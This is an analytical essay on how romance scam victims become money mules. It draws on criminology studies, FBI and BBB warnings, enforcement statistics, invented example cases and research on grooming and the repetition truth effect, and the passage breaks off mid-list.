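# Scam victims turned into money mules and unwitting accomplices

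## Romance scams and money mules

A romance scam is a fraud in which someone feigns love, usually online, to exploit the victim. The scammer, who may be one person or a group, writes as a persona, an invented lover whom the victim believes to be real. *Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025), a review of research on how romance scammers work, reports that nearly 59,000 Americans lost about $697 million this way in 2024. In Dutch cases registered in 2023, victims who lost money lost an average of almost €29,000.

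Some victims also become money mules, receiving money that the scammer has stolen from other people and sending it on. The request can look like a favor between partners. In August 2020, a scammer wanted a victim to receive money stolen from a US pandemic relief program for businesses, and claimed that a manager owed it to the scammer's fake persona. The thesis *Laundering Love* quotes the scammer's message: "i promise the money there is my money and its legit money."

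Pig butchering (in Chinese, *sha zhu pan*) is a romance or friendship scam that leads the victim into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. In the older kind of romance scam, the victim sends money to a lover in trouble, for an air ticket or a hospital bill, usually on a promise of repayment. In pig butchering, the victim expects a profit and may pay through a fake app that the scammers built. Many romance scammers belong to organized groups and some work alone, but only organized groups run pig butchering, and some of the people typing their messages are captives. Westmore and Owen (2025), in *Following the Fraud*, a study for the British defense think tank RUSI, describe KK Park, a compound in Myanmar that at one stage held an estimated 2,000 or more workers, most of them victims of trafficking.

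### What a mule adds

Money laundering means hiding the criminal origin of money so that criminals can spend it without leading the police to themselves. A money mule receives and passes on criminal money at someone else's direction. Some mules know what they are doing and others have no idea. The Department of Justice's *Money Mule Initiative* and the *Public Service Alert* from the FDIC OIG, the inspector general of the US agency that insures bank deposits, use the term for both. A reshipping mule receives goods bought with stolen funds and sends them on, giving the scammer the use of a postal address instead of a bank account.

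*Cybercrime, money mules and situational crime prevention* (Leukfeldt and Kleemans, 2019) examines 14 Dutch police investigations of gangs that used phishing (tricking people into giving up their login details) or malicious software to empty bank accounts. Mules gave these gangs an account to receive the stolen money and a way to withdraw it as cash, and they kept investigators from tracing the core members.

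A local mule is much more useful to a gang because banks compare each payment with the customer's usual habits and stop the ones that look odd, such as a sudden transfer abroad. Phishing and malware gangs therefore need mules in the victim's own country, even when the gang is based in Eastern Europe, as Leukfeldt, Kruisbergen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Organized Financial Cybercrime*. A genuine customer also has an account history. In data that Lloyds Bank gave Westmore and Owen, about 60% of known mule accounts were more than a year old and about 20% were more than five years old.

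The trail breaks because the money moves quickly, as well as because the account is in the mule's name. The same data covered £7.2 million that left known mule accounts over eight weeks in the summer of 2024. Nearly 28% of the money paid into these accounts was gone within 15 minutes, another 25% went within the hour, and less than 15% remained after a day. More than half left by instant bank transfer, nearly a fifth through debit cards and a tenth as cash. These figures come from one bank, which also paid for the study. They cover mules of every kind, and a romance victim who has to read instructions and drive to a branch may well be slower.

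### The scarcity argument

In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2012), Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley argued that online thieves run short of mules, not stolen passwords. Their argument starts from the US Federal Reserve's Regulation E, which limits a customer's liability for an unauthorized electronic transfer to $50 if the customer reports it promptly. Most banks refund the full amount.

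If anyone with a password could move money out of an account irreversibly and without a trace, a dishonest customer could send their own savings to a secret second account, claim fraud, and collect a refund. Banks could not survive that, so they must have made such transfers hard. Banks can reverse payments that need only a password, but a payment they cannot reverse, such as a Western Union transfer, generally requires someone to show identification and sign for it in person.

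The mule bridges the two. The thief uses the stolen password to send money, reversibly, to the mule, and the mule sends it onward irreversibly under their own name. Florêncio and Herley work through a theft of $9,000 in which the mule keeps a 10% commission:

| | Before anyone discovers the fraud | After the refund and the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the emptied account | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
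| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The mule ends up losing the same amount the thief gains. If the mule cannot pay, a bank is left with the debt. A romance scam victim who has already sent their savings to the persona would lose money a second time.

Evidence on quantities and prices suggests that money mules are scarce relative to stolen bank credentials. Researchers who watched one network of infected computers for ten days found 8,310 stolen banking passwords, a rate of about 300,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who claimed to have interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most of them handle a single transfer. At that rate, using every password this network collected would take about 300,000 mules a year. Cisco, the network equipment company, estimated that stolen credentials might outnumber available mules by as much as 10,000 to 1. Sellers on criminal markets asked for 5% or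 less of the balance of the accounts they offered, which suggests that getting the money out is the hard and valuable part.

The price evidence is weaker than it looks. Florêncio and Herley point out that nobody had published an observation of a completed sale on these markets, only of offers. Their earlier paper, *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), also mentions their previous explanation for the low prices, that the markets are full of cheats. Mule recruitment is also not the only possible bottleneck. The earlier paper called it the true one, but the later paper lists it alongside fraud detection by banks. Banks do seem to be good at detecting fraud, since $1.8 million of the $2 million that thieves took from one American firm was recovered.

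Leukfeldt and colleagues later agreed that mules are crucial to phishing and malware attacks on bank customers, and that handling the proceeds is a bottleneck for financial cybercrime generally. But criminals have other ways to get the money out. *Discerning Novel Value Chains in Financial Malware* (van Wegberg, Klievink and van Eeten, 2017) describes three kinds of malware scheme, aimed at consumers, smaller businesses and banks. Attacks on consumers and businesses end with mules, whereas thieves who get inside a bank's systems can mostly do without them, for instance by making cash machines dispense money. The paper also notes that criminals can buy mule recruitment as a service. Ransomware gangs collect in bitcoin, but according to Leukfeldt and colleagues they often still want cash, and converting the bitcoin tends to leave traces.

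None of these studies compares the number of mules thieves want with the number they can find. The Dutch case files could be read either way. The gangs often used hundreds of mules, so supply cannot have been desperately short, but one young man told the police that a recruiter had asked for his bank card several times a day, which suggests that the recruiter did not have many others to choose from. I think this literature shows only that many schemes need mules and that mules are troublesome to obtain.

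This argument also fits romance scams imperfectly, because Regulation E protects people against transfers they did not authorize, and a romance scam victim does authorize the payment. The scammer therefore has less reason to fear an automatic refund and needs a mule mainly to provide a plausible account to receive the money. The argument applies more directly when the victim-turned-mule handles the proceeds of other frauds, as with the pandemic relief money.

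### Fake jobs, quick cash and romance

Many mules think they have found work. In one of the Dutch investigations, the gang sent out mass emails offering a job with a financial company, and a police officer applied. The gang sent a contract to sign, asked for bank details, and then announced that €9,447 had arrived. It told the officer to keep €473 and forward the rest to two people in Russia.

Thirteen of 14 phishing and malware gangs recruited through people they already knew, from the neighborhood, school or a sports club, and simply offered money for the use of an account. Romance was not the main route for any of the 14, though a study of romance scammers would presumably look different. Official warnings also describe recruitment through fake sweepstakes wins, and Westmore and Owen add coercion, for example of trafficking victims. Leukfeldt and Kleemans analyzed interviews with 112 mules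 who admitted helping. At least 40 were still at school or university, 35 were out of work and living on benefits, and 58 said they were in debt.

Recruiting money mules through romance is slower than recruiting them through job advertisements, but it gives the scammer a different kind of helper. Most romance scams last several months, while a job advertisement can reach thousands of people in an afternoon.

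A scammer posing as a romantic partner can ask a victim to move money as a favor, whereas a paid mule takes a cut. Some romance scam victims do receive money for their help. Victims are also less likely to steal. Florêncio and Herley observe that a gang that sends a paid mule too much at once may tempt the mule to keep it. Jessica Tharp, who runs the Central Illinois branch of the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organization, told Public News Service (2019) that fraudsters face very little of this risk with victims who have fallen in love with them. This is her informed opinion, not a measurement, but it is probably right.

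Scammers can use a romance scam victim repeatedly, whereas they could typically use Krebs's paid mules for only one transfer. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, in its 2019 warning *Cyber Actors Use Online Dating Sites To Conduct Confidence/Romance Fraud And Recruit Money Mules*, describes scammers who build a victim's trust over time before asking them to open bank accounts. When a bank closes the account, the scammer either tells the victim to open another or finds a new victim. Some victims also register a company in their own name.

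A scammer can also use the romance to keep exploiting a victim who has no money left, since the victim still has a name, an address and possibly a bank account. Victims become mules when they have no money or have already handed it all over, according to a Better Business Bureau report cited in the Greenwich Free Press article *This Valentine's Day, Don't Get Scammed Looking for Online Romance*.

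### Where laundering fits in a romance scam

Criminologists use the term "crime script" for a step-by-step account of how offenders carry out a crime, divided into scenes like a play. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan built one for romance scams from 50 empirical studies. It has nine scenes:

1. **The setup.** The scammer invents a persona and a profile, and sometimes forges documents. Groups may train new members and give them written playbooks.
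2. **The hunt.** The scammer picks out people who seem wealthy or vulnerable, messages large numbers at random, or works from a list of past victims.
3. **The hook.** First contact takes place on a dating app, on social media, by email, on a forum or in an online game.
4. **The shift.** The conversation moves to private messages, away from the platform's moderators.
5. **Grooming.** The scammer builds trust and attachment, and tries to isolate the victim from friends and family.
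6. **The sting.** The scammer asks for money, often a small sum at first and often because of some invented emergency.
7. **The payout.** The victim pays, by bank or money transfer, gift card, cryptocurrency or fake app.
8. **The squeeze.** When the victim refuses or runs out of money, the scammer turns to threats and blackmail.
9. **The aftermath.** The scammer disappears, or comes back for more, for example by posing as someone who can recover the lost money.

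Scammers skip scenes and return to earlier ones. If the victim balks at a payment, they commonly go back to grooming.

Romance scam victims can become involved in money laundering at the payout stage. Some forward money to other accounts for the scammer, and others empty their own accounts and turn the funds into cash or property. The scammer can later blackmail a victim over the laundering, or over drug smuggling. Having laundered money presumably also makes it harder for victims to report the fraud, since they would have to tell the police about their own part in it.

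A romance scam victim can become a money mule without first paying the scammer, so placing laundering under the payout, as a by-product of the victim's own payments, does not fit every case. In one pattern described by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, the scammer claims to have a business opportunity with investors ready to pay, but no US bank account to receive their money. The victim opens an account and passes the money along.

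The script also has limits that Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan acknowledge. Nobody has yet tested it against court files or other case material. Most of the underlying studies draw on victims, investigators and legal documents, and very few on scammers, so the script describes victims' experiences better than scammers' reasons for choosing one move over another. Most of the studies come from the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom. Earlier models of romance scams frequently left out laundering, and Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan recommend a separate kind of script that traces the money.

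## What the helpers know, and how many there are

Romance scam victims who move stolen money differ widely in how much they understand. The FBI sorts money mules into three grades, which it defined in a July 2019 booklet, the FBI's *Money Mule Awareness*, and in a public notice that December, the FBI's *Money Mules*:

- Unwitting mules "are not aware that they are involved in a bigger criminal scheme." A scammer typically recruits them through a fake romance or a fake job, asks them to receive money from someone they have never met, and may tell them to keep part of it. They act because they trust that the romance or the job exists.
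- Witting mules ignore warning signs of crime, or are willfully blind to what they are doing with the money. Bank employees may have warned them, yet they go on opening accounts in their own names at several banks. They generally began as unwitting mules. They act for money, or because they are unwilling to acknowledge their role.
- Complicit mules know that they are money mules and take part in the larger scheme. They open one account after another to receive criminal money. Some advertise their services with prices, travel abroad to open accounts or recruit other mules. They act for money, or out of loyalty to a criminal group they know.

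"Witting" is a confusing term. It ordinarily describes someone who knows, but the FBI calls a helper who knows "complicit" and uses "witting" for one who avoids knowing. The FDIC OIG has only two categories, and uses "witting" for mules whom criminals recruit without deception. The same person can therefore be "complicit" to the FBI and "witting" to the FDIC OIG.

The FBI's scale works well enough for a public warning. A bank employee can notice that a customer keeps opening accounts without knowing what the customer is thinking. But each grade combines a state of mind, a pattern of conduct and a motive, and in romance scams these often do not all fit the same grade. For example, the FBI lists love as a motive only for people who do not know that a crime is going on. A 2019 Better Business Bureau (BBB) report, covered in Leader Publications' *BBB* (2019), said that victims help out of love,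 fear and the hope of making up their own losses. *Laundering Love* documents that some romance scam victims become knowing launderers.

### Four beliefs

A victim who agrees to move money or parcels may hold any of these beliefs:

1. The partner is real.
2. The money or goods honestly belong to the partner.
3. The task is legal.
4. Nobody is harmed.

All four beliefs are usually false, but a victim can stop believing one and keep the rest. A woman may realize that her task is illegal but still wrongly believe that the man exists. She may think he earned the money honestly and is hiding it from the tax office. Another victim may believe that the lover is real but also a thief.

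A mule who knows the money is stolen may still believe that nobody is harmed, assuming that a bank will cover the loss. If the money was taken with a stolen password, the bank usually does refund the owner, but the loss then falls on the mule. If it came from another romance scam victim, who sent it willingly, that victim may get no refund.

People also hold these beliefs more or less firmly. Fortune (2026) profiled a woman named Jean, who knew "somewhere in the back of her mind" that her online lover Donnie did not exist, but also knew that she would send him money anyway, after months of warnings from everyone in her life. She could truthfully have said that she believed in Donnie or that she didn't. Jean was paying a scammer, not laundering money, but a mule could be in the same state.

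Investigators' accounts seldom separate the four. In News4Jax's *New low* (2019), Detective Andrea Useche described an elderly woman in Columbia County, Florida, who kept sending her online friend money and making transfers for him. Her family found no way to stop her except having her arrested for criminal conspiracy. Useche said that mules hear a whole story about where the money comes from and "think they are doing a favor for a person they are in love with." Her account covers the partner and the source of the money, but not whether the woman thought the transfers were legal, since people sometimes do favors they know are illegal. It is also the detective's interpretation of what the woman believed, not the woman's own testimony.

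In Kent County, Michigan, a woman received packages for a man she had met online and sent them to him overseas. They contained expensive laptops and watches that someone had bought in an online scam. After the scam's victims complained, the sheriff's department investigated her and decided that she had not understood what was happening. The county prosecutor and the FBI both declined to bring charges, according to Leader Publications. She was evidently wrong about the goods, but the article does not cover what she thought about the man or about the rules on shipping electronics abroad for a stranger.

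### Four invented cases

Ruth has been writing for five months to an engineer who works overseas. He tells her that a client owes him $6,000 and can only pay into an American account, so she receives the money and sends it on. She thinks lending her fiancé her account is as legal as lending him her car, and it does not occur to her that anyone could lose money.

Martin does the same for a woman he met on a dating app. Deposits arrive from three strangers, and one is marked "for your hospital bill." She has never mentioned a hospital. He thinks of calling the bank but does not, because he is afraid of what he would hear.

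Dana's lover says that the money is his savings and that he wants to keep it from his former wife's lawyers. Dana is fairly sure, correctly, that helping him is a crime. She has no doubt that he exists or that the money is his, and she thinks his former wife has already had more than enough.

Paul has lost $40,000 and has realized that the woman he loved never existed. The scammer now offers to pay him back if he accepts some transfers, which Paul knows come from other victims, and threatens to send his private photos to his daughter if he refuses.

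| | Partner is real | Money is honestly the partner's | Task is legal | Nobody is harmed | FBI grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Believes it | Believes it | Believes it | Believes it | Unwitting |
| Martin | Mostly believes it | Avoids asking | Avoids asking | Avoids asking | Witting |
| Dana | Believes it | Believes it | Knows it is not | Believes it | None fits |
| Paul | Knows she is not | Knows it is not | Knows it is not | Knows people are | Complicit, on knowledge alone |

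Ruth fits the FBI's definition of an unwitting mule. Martin is willfully blind, which many courts treat as knowledge, but that classification depends on what he is avoiding. If the deposits had looked ordinary and he had wondered only whether her photographs were genuine, he would still be avoiding a painful question, but it would be about his romance, and a doubtful photograph is not obviously a warning sign of money laundering.

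Dana does not fit any of these categories. She thinks this is a private matter between two people and is unaware of any "bigger criminal scheme," so she is unwitting under the FBI's wording. Yet she knowingly breaks the law. She is not ignoring a warning sign either, because she has considered the illegality and accepted it. A bank employee who told her the transfer was illegal would be telling her what she already knew.

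Paul knows as much as a professional who sells the use of bank accounts at a listed price, and the FBI's scale puts them in the same grade. The FBI's *Money Mules* notice warns that criminals may threaten or attack mules and their families if they stop, but the scale's three grades measure only knowledge, not how free someone is to refuse. Paul's two reasons for helping also differ. If he helps out of fear, he might stop once he felt safe. If he helps to get his $40,000 back, he is still deceived, because he believes the scammer will keep a bargain. So the list of four beliefs is also incomplete.

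A single grade for each person also hides change over time. Martin may have been just like Ruth until the third deposit, so one would have to ask what he believed at each transfer. Journal of Accountancy's *Keeping an eye out for money mules* (2019) describes an Oregon man who opened numerous business accounts over several years and forwarded money from romance scam victims overseas, continuing after repeated warnings from federal authorities. In June 2019 a court sentenced him to three years' probation and $184,230 in restitution. Continuing after a warning is typical of mules the FBI calls witting, and opening account after account is typical of those it calls complicit. His conduct fits both grades but does not show what he believed when he opened the first account.

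### Where "20 to 30 percent" comes from

The best-known figure for how many romance scam victims become money mules comes from the BBB report *Fall in Love – Go to Jail*, published in February 2019. Local news outlets Leader Publications and News4Jax reported as fact that 20 to 30 percent of romance scam victims were used as mules in 2018, and that these victims numbered in the thousands.

The figure was an estimate that Comparitech, a consumer technology site, traces to Terrill Caplan of Fraud Aid, an organization that advocates for fraud victims. Nothing in the coverage suggests that it came from a survey or a count of case files. Caplan presumably knew a great many cases, so the estimate is worth something, but it could easily be too high. Victims who have unknowingly laundered money and are now in trouble with a bank or the police have more reason to contact such an organization than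 victims who have only lost money.

Readers could also easily mistake the figure for an official one. When the FBI published its warning about dating sites in August 2019, WeLiveSecurity (2019), a computer security news site, summarized it and added that up to 30 percent of victims had been used as mules. The site correctly credited the BBB, but a hurried reader would probably remember the number as the FBI's. In the warning, the FBI wrote only that a victim may become a mule "in some situations." It reported that more than 18,000 people filed complaints of confidence or romance fraud with its Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2018, up from more than 15,000 the year before, and that their reported losses rose from $211 million to $362 million. It did not estimate what share of them had moved money for the scammer.

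The BBB's numbers are hard to reconcile. Public News Service reported from the same study that there might be a million romance scam victims in the United States. Twenty to 30 percent of a million is 200,000 to 300,000 people, far more than "thousands" suggests. "Thousands" does fit the number of complaints. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received 21,000 romance fraud complaints in 2018, and 20 to 30 percent of those is 4,200 to 6,300. The BBB may have meant that thousands of mules were known and many more were not. The coverage also gives no period for the million victims, whereas the 20 to 30 percent refers to a single year.

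The BBB's estimate and the FBI's warning date from 2018 and 2019. Pig butchering has since become a much larger business, and a scammer who collects cryptocurrency through a fake investment app may have less use for a victim's bank account, or may use it differently. Even if the estimated share was right then, there is no good reason to assume it has stayed the same.

### What the enforcement campaigns counted

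In March 2019, the US Department of Justice announced that three federal agencies had taken action against 600 money mules, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The action could be an interview, a warning letter, a civil suit or a criminal case, and the total counted them together.

The department's annual Money Mule Initiative produced much larger totals. In ten weeks of 2021, agencies acted against about 4,750 suspected mules, according to the Department of Justice. Nearly all of them probably received only a letter. The Administration for Community Living, a US agency for older and disabled people, posted a statement that law enforcement delivered over 4,650 warning letters during one year's initiative. That number is so close to the 2021 total that it most likely comes from the same campaign, in which case letters made up about 98 percent of the actions.

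The Justice Department's *U.S. Law Enforcement Takes Action Against More Than 3,000 Money Mules* gives a clear breakdown for a later campaign, in which agencies served about 2,970 letters and prosecutors charged more than 20 people. The release is marked as updated in February 2025, but its number, 24-598, dates it to 2024. Since the initiative runs each fall, the figures probably describe the campaign that began in the fall of 2023.

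| US announcement | People acted against | Warning letters | People charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 600 | Not separated | Not separated |
| 2021 campaign | About 4,750 | Probably over 4,650 | Not separated |
| Announced in 2024 | Over 3,000 | About 2,970 | More than 20 |

Some letter recipients in the last row may have known quite well what they were doing while prosecutors lacked the evidence to prove it, so the row does not separate 2,970 innocent people from 20 criminals. A letter tells someone that they are helping a fraud and what may happen if they continue. Agencies can send one without establishing what the person knew, and it must be far cheaper than a prosecution. The department described the letters as a way to educate and deter people who had become mules unknowingly, but that describes their purpose and is not a finding about each recipient.

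The people whom prosecutors did charge look little like victims of romance scams. The department described three cases with ten defendants, all accused of acting knowingly, and did not mention that any of them had first been a victim. Five in New Jersey allegedly collected cash at the homes of elderly people, often under false names. Two in North Carolina allegedly laundered more than $4.5 million from romance scams and frauds against businesses, and kept a portion. Three in Missouri allegedly collected and passed on money from victims of a tech support scam, and one of them allegedly recruited college students as couriers.

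Europol, the European Union's police agency, helps run the European Money Mule Action, a yearly operation that began in 2016 and has since expanded to countries as far away as Colombia and Australia. The results below cover mules of every kind. The 2023 figures come from the European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*, and those for 2022 and 2021 come from the federation's earlier announcements.

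| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests | Arrests per 100 mules identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 | 10 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 | 28 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 | 9 |

Between 2021 and 2022 the reported number of mules fell by half while arrests rose by more than a third. The police forces and banks taking part probably changed how they searched or what they counted, since it is very unlikely that half of Europe's money mules gave up in a year. An arrest is more serious than a letter but is not a conviction, and the announcements do not separate the mules by what they knew.

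British evidence is more limited. Scottish police arrested and charged 29 people with money laundering in April 2019, nine of them teenagers, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The Lloyds data in the RUSI study cover only accounts that the bank had already recognized as mule accounts, so they cannot provide a national total or the number of mules who were in love.

### Multiplying complaints by the share

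The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) does not list money muling as a crime type, so there is no direct count. The obvious way to get a current American estimate is to apply the BBB's share to the report's 23,159 complaints of confidence or romance fraud. Losses in those complaints totaled $929 million, or about $40,000 per complaint.

| Starting number | Size | 20 percent | 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
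| FBI romance complaints, 2018 | Over 18,000 | 3,600 | 5,400 |
| FBI romance complaints, 2025 | 23,159 | 4,600 | 6,900 |
| BBB's possible number of US victims | 1 million | 200,000 | 300,000 |

The estimated share of mules a campaign has reached depends almost entirely on the starting number. The 2025 complaints imply 4,600 to 6,900 mules, so a campaign that reached 3,000 people would have found 43 to 65 percent of that number. If the estimate starts from the million victims instead, the same campaign would have reached 1 to 1.5 percent.

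Even the smaller estimate compares two different groups. The campaigns also reached professional launderers, couriers for other scams and people who thought they had a job, and the department did not say how many had been recruited through a romance. The FBI's complaint category covers false family relationships and friendships as well as romances.

The category is also too narrow in one way, because someone whose online lover led them into a fake investment may be counted under investment fraud. The FBI received 72,984 investment fraud complaints in 2025. Adding all of them to the romance complaints would raise the estimate to between 19,000 and 29,000 mules, which is surely too high, because many investment frauds involve no romance. Fortune gives a higher figure for romance scams in 2025, more than 49,000 Americans, which is about twice the number of romance complaints to the FBI.

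### Why nobody knows how many were unwitting

Most victims of online fraud probably never appear in these figures. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) estimates that online scams and crimes cost at least $119 billion in 2024, about seven times the $16.6 billion that people reported to the FBI. That ratio can't be used to scale up the number of romance complaints, because it compares sums of money and covers every kind of online scam. Mules may also be less likely than other victims to report, because they would have to admit their own part in the fraud.

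Police figures have a different bias, and its direction is hard to tell. Steve Baker, the former FTC official who prepared the BBB report, told Journal of Accountancy that investigators turn first to whoever's name is on the account. They can easily find someone like Ruth, who uses her own name at her own bank, but not a courier who gives a false name. That would overrepresent unwitting mules in the figures. But people who move money for years and ignore warnings give investigators many more chances to notice them, which would overrepresent witting and complicit mules.

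The BBB reported that prosecutors mostly do not want to charge unwitting participants who gained nothing and who stop as soon as they realize their role. This is humane, but it also means that a mule who persuades an investigator of their ignorance may receive only a letter. Guilty and innocent mules alike will tell the police that they believed in the romance. Baker himself said that some participants know what is going on and take a percentage.

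A charge is not reliable evidence of knowledge either. Leader Publications reported that police in Florida arrested an 80-year-old woman on a charge of felony grand theft after she agreed to collect money through her bank account for a man from a dating website. The account of her arrest does not show whether she knew the money was stolen or was in Ruth's position.

Shame can distort the record in the opposite direction from self-protection. Someone who has learned the truth may insist that they suspected it all along, because it is less humiliating to have taken a risk than to have been fooled.

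Messages exchanged at the time are better evidence of what a mule knew than anything the mule says afterwards. A researcher could randomly sample accounts that banks had closed for muling, obtain the related conversations, and record what the person seemed to believe at each transfer about the partner, the money, the law and the people who might lose money. The sample would still miss mules whom no bank had noticed.

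## How affection is turned into criminal help

Christopher Huhn analyzed more than 134,000 texts between three romance scammers and 22 victims for *Laundering Love*, his 2023 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. He also interviewed three romance scam victims in person. He wanted to find out how victims become money mules and why some don't.

Three of the 22 victims knowingly helped to launder money. Their conversations make up 87 percent of the texts, an average of about 39,000 each, compared with about 900 for each of the other 19. A couple exchanging 100 texts a day would need more than a year to reach 39,000. None of the people Huhn interviewed had moved money for a scammer, so his evidence about victims who knowingly become mules comes from those three sets of messages.

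### The premises come first

Huhn found that the scammers kept repeating the claims their later requests would depend on, which he calls "scheme-relevant premises." A scammer might repeatedly tell the victim that the two of them are in love, or that a large inheritance is on its way. The repetition starts at the beginning and continues until the victim is committing crimes.

The message about the pandemic relief money is a good example of a request that rests on such claims. The scammer vouches for the money, but also calls the transfer a chance to be together, promises that nothing bad will happen and adds, "i trust you that is why you my beneficiary." Written out as an argument, it goes roughly like this:

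1. We love each other and want to be together.
2. This money is mine, and it is legitimate.
3. I trust you, so I have chosen you to receive it.
4. Receiving it will bring us together.
5. So you should let it into your account.

A victim who has accepted the first four steps has little reason to refuse the fifth. Refusing may feel like calling their partner a liar. And if they have been hearing about love, trust and the money for months, little in the request is new to them.

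In Huhn's theory, a romantically lonely person keeps talking to a scammer who repeats these premises. The victim gives in to requests that exploit the premises and eventually decides to help with a crime. Earlier researchers used "grooming" to mean the time a scammer spends preparing a victim to hand over money. Huhn redefines it as the strategic use of a particular psychological effect, and extends it to preparing a victim to launder money.

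That definition assumes that grooming works by exploiting one psychological effect, which leaves no room to ask whether it works in some other way. The word "strategic" may also overstate how well the scammers understand what they are doing. Some follow written playbooks and would repeat themselves whether or not they had any theory of why it worked. Genuine couples also say "I love you" every day, though they are less likely to talk constantly about an inheritance.

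### Why repeated claims feel true

Huhn is referring to the repetition-induced truth effect, the tendency to judge a statement truer the more often one has encountered it. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino demonstrated it in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977). College students rated how true 60 plausible statements seemed, on a seven-point scale, in each of three sessions two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared in every session, and the rest were new each time. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the new statements did not rise.

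The usual explanation is that a familiar statement takes less effort to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. This habit makes some sense, because in ordinary life a repeated claim has often come from several people, who may have had separate reasons to believe it. But a victim who hears about the inheritance 50 times has heard it from only one person, so the repetition adds no evidence.

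The experiment supports only part of Huhn's argument. The students had no stake in the statements they judged, and they only had to circle a number. A rise of half a point does not show whether anyone would wire stolen money. Most of the rise came with the second hearing. If romance scams follow the same pattern, the thousandth declaration of love adds almost nothing to the victim's belief, and the enormous number of texts the three mules exchanged matters less than it seems to.

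The scammer in Huhn's example asserts both that the love is real and that the money is legitimate. A victim who knowingly launders money believes the first claim but not the second. If scammers repeat both, repetition alone can't explain why such a victim believes only one. Perhaps scammers talk about love far more often than about the law. It seems at least as likely that victims want the love to be real and have no such feelings about the money.

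### Knowing about the crime and believing in the partner

Huhn also found that a person can be a romance scam victim and a knowing money launderer at the same time. Such people recognize that the transfers are criminal but deny that the whole relationship is a scam, much like Dana, who knew that hiding her lover's savings was illegal but never doubted that he existed. Huhn suggests that this combination comes from a common error of judgment, connected with the repetition-induced truth effect, rather than from the victim's personality.

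It may not take much of an error, since plenty of real people have criminal partners. It is harder to explain why someone would go ahead, and for this Huhn turns to *The Ties That Bind* (2015), Free and Murphy's study of why people commit fraud together. Free and Murphy found that emotional ties, or "affective bonds," can be the basis for co-offending, and that an intimate relationship can justify a crime even to people who are not generally inclined to commit any. Applied to romance scams, this suggests that a victim may prefer breaking the law to returning to the loneliness they felt before the relationship.

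The truth effect might explain why repetition leads a victim to believe that the partner is real, but that belief alone is not a reason to launder money for him. Attachment gives the victim a reason. This explanation also depends on a characteristic of the victim, since someone with a full life and many friends has less to fear from losing an online lover. Huhn's own theory begins with a lonely victim, so his claim that personality is not responsible should probably apply only to the mistaken belief and not to the decision to help.

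The comparison with other co-offenders is imperfect. When two spouses cheat an employer together, both usually know what they are doing, and both may go to prison. A romance scam victim believes that the scammer is their partner in both the relationship and the crime, but the scammer feels no affection for them and the paperwork is in the victim's name.

### Small favors and disguised requests

In CBS News' *Romance scammers turn victims into "money mules"*, James Barnacle, the head of the FBI's financial crimes section, said that the scammer keeps asking as long as the victim keeps giving, and that "we see an expansion of the ask." Increasingly, the expanded request is for help moving money.

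Scammers commonly use what psychologists call the foot-in-the-door technique. They first ask for something small, such as the price of a plane ticket, so that the victim will find it easier to agree to something large. *Tainted Love* (Bilz, Shepherd and Johnson, 2023), a review of 44 studies, also describes scammers who instead open with a very large sum and let the victim negotiate it down.

Agreeing to a small request may lead victims to see helping as part of the relationship, making them more willing to help again. Small requests also let the scammer find out who is willing. A scammer who drops everyone who refuses to buy a plane ticket will be left with unusually compliant victims, even if buying the ticket made none of them more compliant. Most accounts of escalation do not distinguish between these two effects, which look the same to an outside observer.

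The first favors may not involve money. An American postal worker told CBS News that a man she was dating in person started by asking her to pick up his dry cleaning, collect something from Macy's or give him a lift while his car was in the shop. She called these "things that people in relationships do." Over time the requests became more involved. Prosecutors accused her of helping him and another man set up bank accounts and move the proceeds of fraud. She had pleaded not guilty and was awaiting trial when she gave the interview, so she had a strong reason to make the story sound innocent. Still, a gradual start is easy to believe, because the early favors she described are ordinary ones.

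In *The Language of Romance Crimes*, Carter (2024) analyzed 71 extracts from 30 cases of romance fraud. Carter argues that victims do not see the scammer as a stranger and that the scammer hides the request for money within the romance, whereas public warnings tend to describe a sudden demand from a stranger. The scammer may present the request as a short-term loan, an investment or a joint project. Some victims offer the money without being asked and feel that the decision was their own.

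AlphaGalileo's *It's grooming, not gullibility* describes Carter's analysis of a conversation between a victim it calls Roger and a scammer posing as a military officer named Camilla. In the method she calls "drip-feed", the scammer introduces the subject of money so gradually that the victim volunteers it. Carter's analysis mainly concerns victims' own money and intimate pictures, but the same method could presumably lead a victim to offer a bank account without a request that might arouse suspicion.

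Carter chose her extracts as representative moments from each stage of the fraud. They are good evidence of how scammers talk, but they can't show how often disguised requests succeed or whether blunt ones would succeed less often.

A man calling himself Frank Borg courted Laura Kowal, an Illinois widow, and then drew her into laundering money. In the first months, he sent her love notes and spent hours with her on the phone. By the second year, according to CBS News, he was giving her methodical instructions for setting up fake companies and bank accounts. She lost $1.5 million. Her daughter, Kelly Gowe, later discovered that her mother had also opened accounts for him, bought a prepaid phone and created fake dating profiles on his behalf, which would have helped him find new victims. Federal investigators were looking into Kowal's companies when she drowned in the Mississippi River in 2020.

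### A courier who did not know

*Drug mule for love* (Whitty, 2021) was the first in-depth study of a romance scam victim involved in drug trafficking. Scammers had used the woman as a courier without her knowledge, and she faced arrest for trafficking. Whitty read her chat logs and emails and interviewed her, her relatives and her legal team.

Whitty found techniques that earlier research had already identified, and named several new ones. Some of the names are familiar from elsewhere in psychology, while others are harder to interpret:

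- "Positively and negatively framing messages" means presenting things as a gain or as a loss. A scammer could describe the same trip as the start of a life together, or warn that missing it would ruin everything. People often respond differently to the two even when the facts are the same.
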